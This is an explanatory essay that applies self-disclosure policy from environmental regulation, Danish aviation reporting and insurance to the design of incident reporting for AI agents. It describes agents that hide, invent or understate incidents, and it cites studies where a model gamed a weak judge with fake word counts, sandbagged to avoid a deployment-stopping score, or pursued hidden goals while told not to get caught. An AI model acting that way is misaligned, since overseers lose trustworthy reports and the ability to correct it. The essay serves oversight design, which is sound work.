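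| | High-cost firm | Low-cost firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying, per period | 345 | 78 |
| Cost of auditing and repairs, per period | 150 | 130 |
| Deliberate violations without leniency | 100% of periods | None |
| Deliberate violations with leniency | 64% of periods | 64% of periods |

Without leniency, neither firm audits itself. With leniency, both firms violate deliberately in the good group, then comply, audit and disclose their leaks in the bad group. The high-cost firm's behavior improves, because disclosure helps it leave the bad group only if an inspector doesn't find a deliberate violation, which gives it a reason to comply as well. The low-cost firm used to comply in the good group to stay out of the bad one. Now that it can return more easily, it no longer complies there.

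The effects occur only within narrow ranges of compliance costs. At these audit costs, the high-cost firm starts to comply only if compliance costs between about 338 and 349, and the low-cost firm stops complying only if compliance costs between about 76 and 79.5. But Stafford points out that nobody knows how many real firms fall within such ranges. A lower fine for firms that disclose, or a better chance of leaving the bad group after disclosing, increases auditing and disclosure but may reduce compliance.

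An AI agent loses little by reporting an incident if the report doesn't add to its review. But if reporting shortens a review already in place, the agent has less reason to be careful while its record is good, and a reason to invent incidents when its record is bad. Stafford rules out invented violations by assuming a penalty heavy enough to deter them.

In this model, firms in the good group never disclose a leak if disclosure carries any fine, because inspectors can't find a leak once it has been repaired and the firms gain nothing by reporting it. The coding agent that restores a file from a backup is in the same position if nobody checks the log. No discount, however large, will make it report unless it is already somewhat reluctant to hide the incident or gets something in return.

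### The EPA's Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered this kind of leniency since December 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a facility that discloses a violation can avoid the whole punitive part of the penalty if it meets nine conditions, which Stafford sets out. In short, the facility must:

1. find the violation through an environmental audit or a systematic internal check
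2. find it voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law requires
3. disclose it within 21 days
4. disclose it before anyone announces an inspection or gives notice of a lawsuit
5. repair any harm and correct the violation within 60 days, unless technical problems prevent this
6. take steps to stop it happening again
7. have had no similar violation there in the past three years, or at its owner's other sites in the past five
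8. have caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and have broken no existing order or agreement
9. cooperate with EPA.

The facility still has to pay back any money it saved by breaking the rules, such as the cost of several months of skipped tests. Otherwise it could profit by breaking the rules on purpose and then reporting it. Similarly, if an AI agent saves two hours by skipping a required check and then reports this, an overseer could waive the extra review but should still make the agent run the check.

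In 2005, EPA regulated about 1.1 million facilities and inspected or evaluated 21,000. About 1,500 facilities disclosed a violation that year. For 2001 to 2005, Stafford found data on penalty reductions for 70% of disclosures, and 97% of these had led to a complete waiver of penalties. A complete waiver is close to the optimal fine in Kaplow and Shavell's model. If EPA's inspections were random and no one else inspected, a facility would face about a 2% chance of inspection per year, so the fine for a self-report should be about 2% of the normal one.

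The main objection is that facilities mostly disclosed trivial violations. Stafford cites a study by Pfaff and Sanchirico, who found that most disclosures between 1994 and 1999 concerned reporting and recordkeeping. They suggested that some might be "red herrings" meant to distract regulators from worse problems or discourage inspections. In earlier work, Stafford found that disclosures make later inspections less likely, and found no significant evidence that the federal policy had affected compliance with hazardous-waste rules.

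The evidence that facilities disclose mostly trivial violations is weaker than it looks. The policy's eighth condition excludes violations that did serious harm, so EPA will receive mostly small ones even if every facility is honest. EPA's later data aren't detailed enough to show whether the pattern continued. The policy still operates in a version from 2000, with guidance that EPA consolidated in 2021, according to JD Supra's *How EPA’s Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*. In fiscal year 2025, EPA processed 538 disclosures or agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities. The drop from earlier years doesn't necessarily mean that fewer facilities now disclose, because EPA has changed how it reports these figures.

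Denying the discount for repeat violations would suit AI agents poorly. It stops a facility from breaking the same rule every year and confessing each time. But an overseer particularly wants to hear about a mistake that an agent keeps making, and withdrawing the discount after the first report gives the agent a reason to hide the mistake when it happens again.

### Legal protection for aviation reports

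Pilots and air traffic controllers often know about dangerous mistakes that nobody else noticed. In 1997, a freedom-of-information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Christensen (2007), one of the authority's directors, says in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that the number of reports in 1998 was half that of 1996. In the Netherlands, three controllers were prosecuted over a 1998 incident at Schiphol, in which an airliner abandoned its take-off because another aircraft was crossing the runway. The controllers received no punishment, but Moxon reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, cites a 50% drop in reports after the case as an example of how prosecution discourages reporting.

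In 2001, Denmark made it compulsory to report aviation incidents, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose the reports, and barred prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. Denmark presented the early results to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75%, and the aviation authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 24% of them, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control. A guide by GAIN Working Group E, an aviation-safety group, cites an official at Denmark's air traffic service who said there were about 15 air traffic control reports a year before the law changed.

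The increase in flight reports is less impressive given the earlier fall. If they halved after 1996 and then rose by 75%, they were still about an eighth below their 1996 level. The increase in air traffic reports is too large to be just a recovery from an earlier fall, but we can't tell which part of the law caused it, because Denmark introduced compulsory reporting, confidentiality and immunity together, along with new reporting forms. More reports also don't always mean more confessions. *Reporting culture*, from Finland's transport agency Traficom, notes that people tend to report other people's mistakes first and their own organisation's only later.

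There is some evidence that the reports made flying safer. They revealed a problem with runway incursions (an aircraft or vehicle being on a runway when it shouldn't be), mainly among leisure pilots at one airport with a complicated layout. The authority ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Recorded incursions in private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The fall could mean that pilots stopped reporting incursions, but Christensen's figures show no general collapse in reporting, and the authority received an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007.

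SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the limits of this protection. Reporters must file within 72 hours, and the law doesn't protect them in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. It also protects only those who report, so if a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller gets immunity only by reporting it too. This makes silence riskier whenever someone else saw what happened. An overseer could apply the same rule to agents that work together, so that an agent gets the discount only for its own report, regardless of which agent reports first.

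An employer can still retrain a controller who reports a mistake, or restrict the positions the controller works in. SKYbrary stresses that the purpose is to restore competence, never to punish. This may reassure a person, but it matters less for an AI agent that dislikes delay, because four weeks of close review slow its work just as much whether the company calls them a safety measure or a punishment.

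### Confessions from AI models

Developers can go further than regulators, because they control what a model gets rewarded for in training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task and admits it therefore keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and also gets a reward for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

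In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess an average of 4.4% of the time. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If it broke instructions half the time, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. When asked for sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge often accepted them. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they still became more accurate during training, and by the end the model reported nearly every failure.

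Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing a coding test honestly and a 50% chance of tricking it. Cheating earns more reward on the test, on average. But if the model can show how it cheated, and has more than a 50% chance of convincing the judge, admitting it earns more than trying to trick the judge again. The argument is weaker for incidents that are hard to prove, or for agents that gain something outside the confession by lying.

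OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Results on one test of deliberate underperformance appeared to get worse with training. Many of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but left out that it did so to avoid a score that would stop its deployment. An overseer would care more about that reason than about the wrong answers. Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

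These tests provoked bad behaviour in the main answer but mostly gave the model no particular reason to lie in the confession. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) put more pressure on the model in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked, then gave them hidden goals and told them not to get caught. Questioning the trained models to detect hidden goals scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The untrained model lied, and questioning it scored 0. Both methods rely on asking the model, so they would fit the earlier rule requiring a statement after every task.

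Rewarding confessions separately in training differs from treating them leniently in deployment. Under Kaplow and Shavell's discount, offenders who report themselves still face a penalty large enough to deter them, whereas a confession in training doesn't change the reward for the main answer. Confessions therefore reveal bad behaviour without preventing it, as OpenAI acknowledges, and something else has to make the model careful. In deployment, a confession may also have consequences it never had in training, such as close review, which may give the agent a reason to leave something out. If the resulting flags or delays then affect later training, honest confessions will count against the model.

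An overseer could avoid this by following Denmark's approach. It could use confessions to fix problems and estimate how often incidents happen, and raise the penalty score only for incidents it found independently. But then it couldn't use a confession to decide which agent to watch.

Even when confessions and main answers are rewarded separately, confession training can still affect the main answer because it changes the same weights that produce it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest persona in an add-on set of weights that stays switched off during the main task, so training the persona can't change how the model does that task. But the record of what the persona admits could still affect later training.

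### Grading by severity

An overseer could also penalize minor incidents less than serious ones. Traditional bonus-malus systems ignore the size of a claim, so a driver loses as much discount for a scratched door as for a wrecked car. Ragulina (2017), in *Bonus-malus systems with different claim types and varying deductibles*, describes a system with four premium levels in which larger claims move the driver up further. The average loss in the main example is 2, and premiums run from 0.16 to 0.44. For a driver at the cheapest level with no further accidents, and ignoring interest, a claim costs:

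| Size of claim | Levels moved up | Total extra premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 0.39 |
| Over 2 | 3 | 0.66 |

Ragulina argues that grading reduces hunger for bonus but doesn't calculate by how much, though the premiums allow a rough estimate. If every claim moved this driver up three levels, the driver would hide losses below 0.66, which make up 28% of accidents in the example. With grading, the driver would hide only losses below 0.17, or 8% of accidents.

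Grading creates a new incentive to understate the damage. A driver with a loss of 1.1 who claims for only 1 gives up 0.1 of the insurer's payment but saves 0.22 in premiums. A driver with a loss of 1.5 would give up too much of the payment for this to be worthwhile. An AI agent that calls a serious incident minor gives up no such payment. Railway staff in Britain also had little to lose by understating harm, and many apparently recorded reportable injuries as too minor to report.

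Kaplow and Shavell's model with several kinds of harmful act offers a remedy. People report which act they committed, if any, and the authority checks some of the reports. Anyone it catches lying pays the maximum penalty. Suppose that the maximum is 20 and the penalties for honest reports are 2 for a minor incident and 6 for a serious one. The lowest rates of checking that keep everyone honest are:

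| What the agent reports | Penalty | Chance of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30% |
| A minor incident | 2 | 22% |
| A serious incident | 6 | 0% |

An agent with a serious incident then expects to lose 6 whatever it reports. If it calls the incident minor, it loses 2 and has a 22% chance of losing another 18. Without checks on minor reports, it would lose 4 less by mislabelling the incident. An overseer therefore has to check reports of minor incidents nearly as often as tasks without a report. It would still investigate serious incidents to repair the damage, but it needn't suspect the agent of exaggerating. The penalty for serious incidents also can't be much higher, because raising it to 12 would require checks on 60% of the tasks with no reported incident.

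A simpler rule would give minor incidents no weight, so that agents have almost no reason to hide them. But agents then have less reason to be careful if luck decides how serious an incident is. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file, and there is a 1% chance that no backup exists. If only unrecoverable deletions count, with a penalty of 10, the average penalty for a careless deletion is 0.1. The overseer could grade incidents by the risk the agent took instead of by the outcome, but that takes more judgement.

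Minor incidents also provide early warning. Suppose an agent has two minor incidents a week and a serious one every 50 weeks, and an update triples both rates. An overseer who sees only serious incidents waits about 17 weeks on average for the first one, and a single incident is weak evidence that the rate has changed. An overseer who also sees minor incidents might count six in the first week, which would have less than a 2% chance of happening at the old rate. Christensen argues for collecting reports of minor aviation incidents for a related reason, that small departures from the rules can gradually become normal practice.

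These warnings depend only on agents continuing to report minor incidents, so the overseer can record the incidents without raising the score. When minor incidents cluster, somebody should still look for a cause, such as a misleading prompt or a faulty tool. But if the usual response is to review the reporting agent more closely, minor incidents carry a penalty again.

The overseer also has to decide who classifies an incident. At Denmark's aviation authority, a specialist made the final classification of every report. An overseer of AI agents could give this job to a person or a second model and ask the reporting agent only for the facts. The agent could still leave out the fact that makes an incident serious, such as a missing backup, so whoever classifies it can't rely on the report alone.
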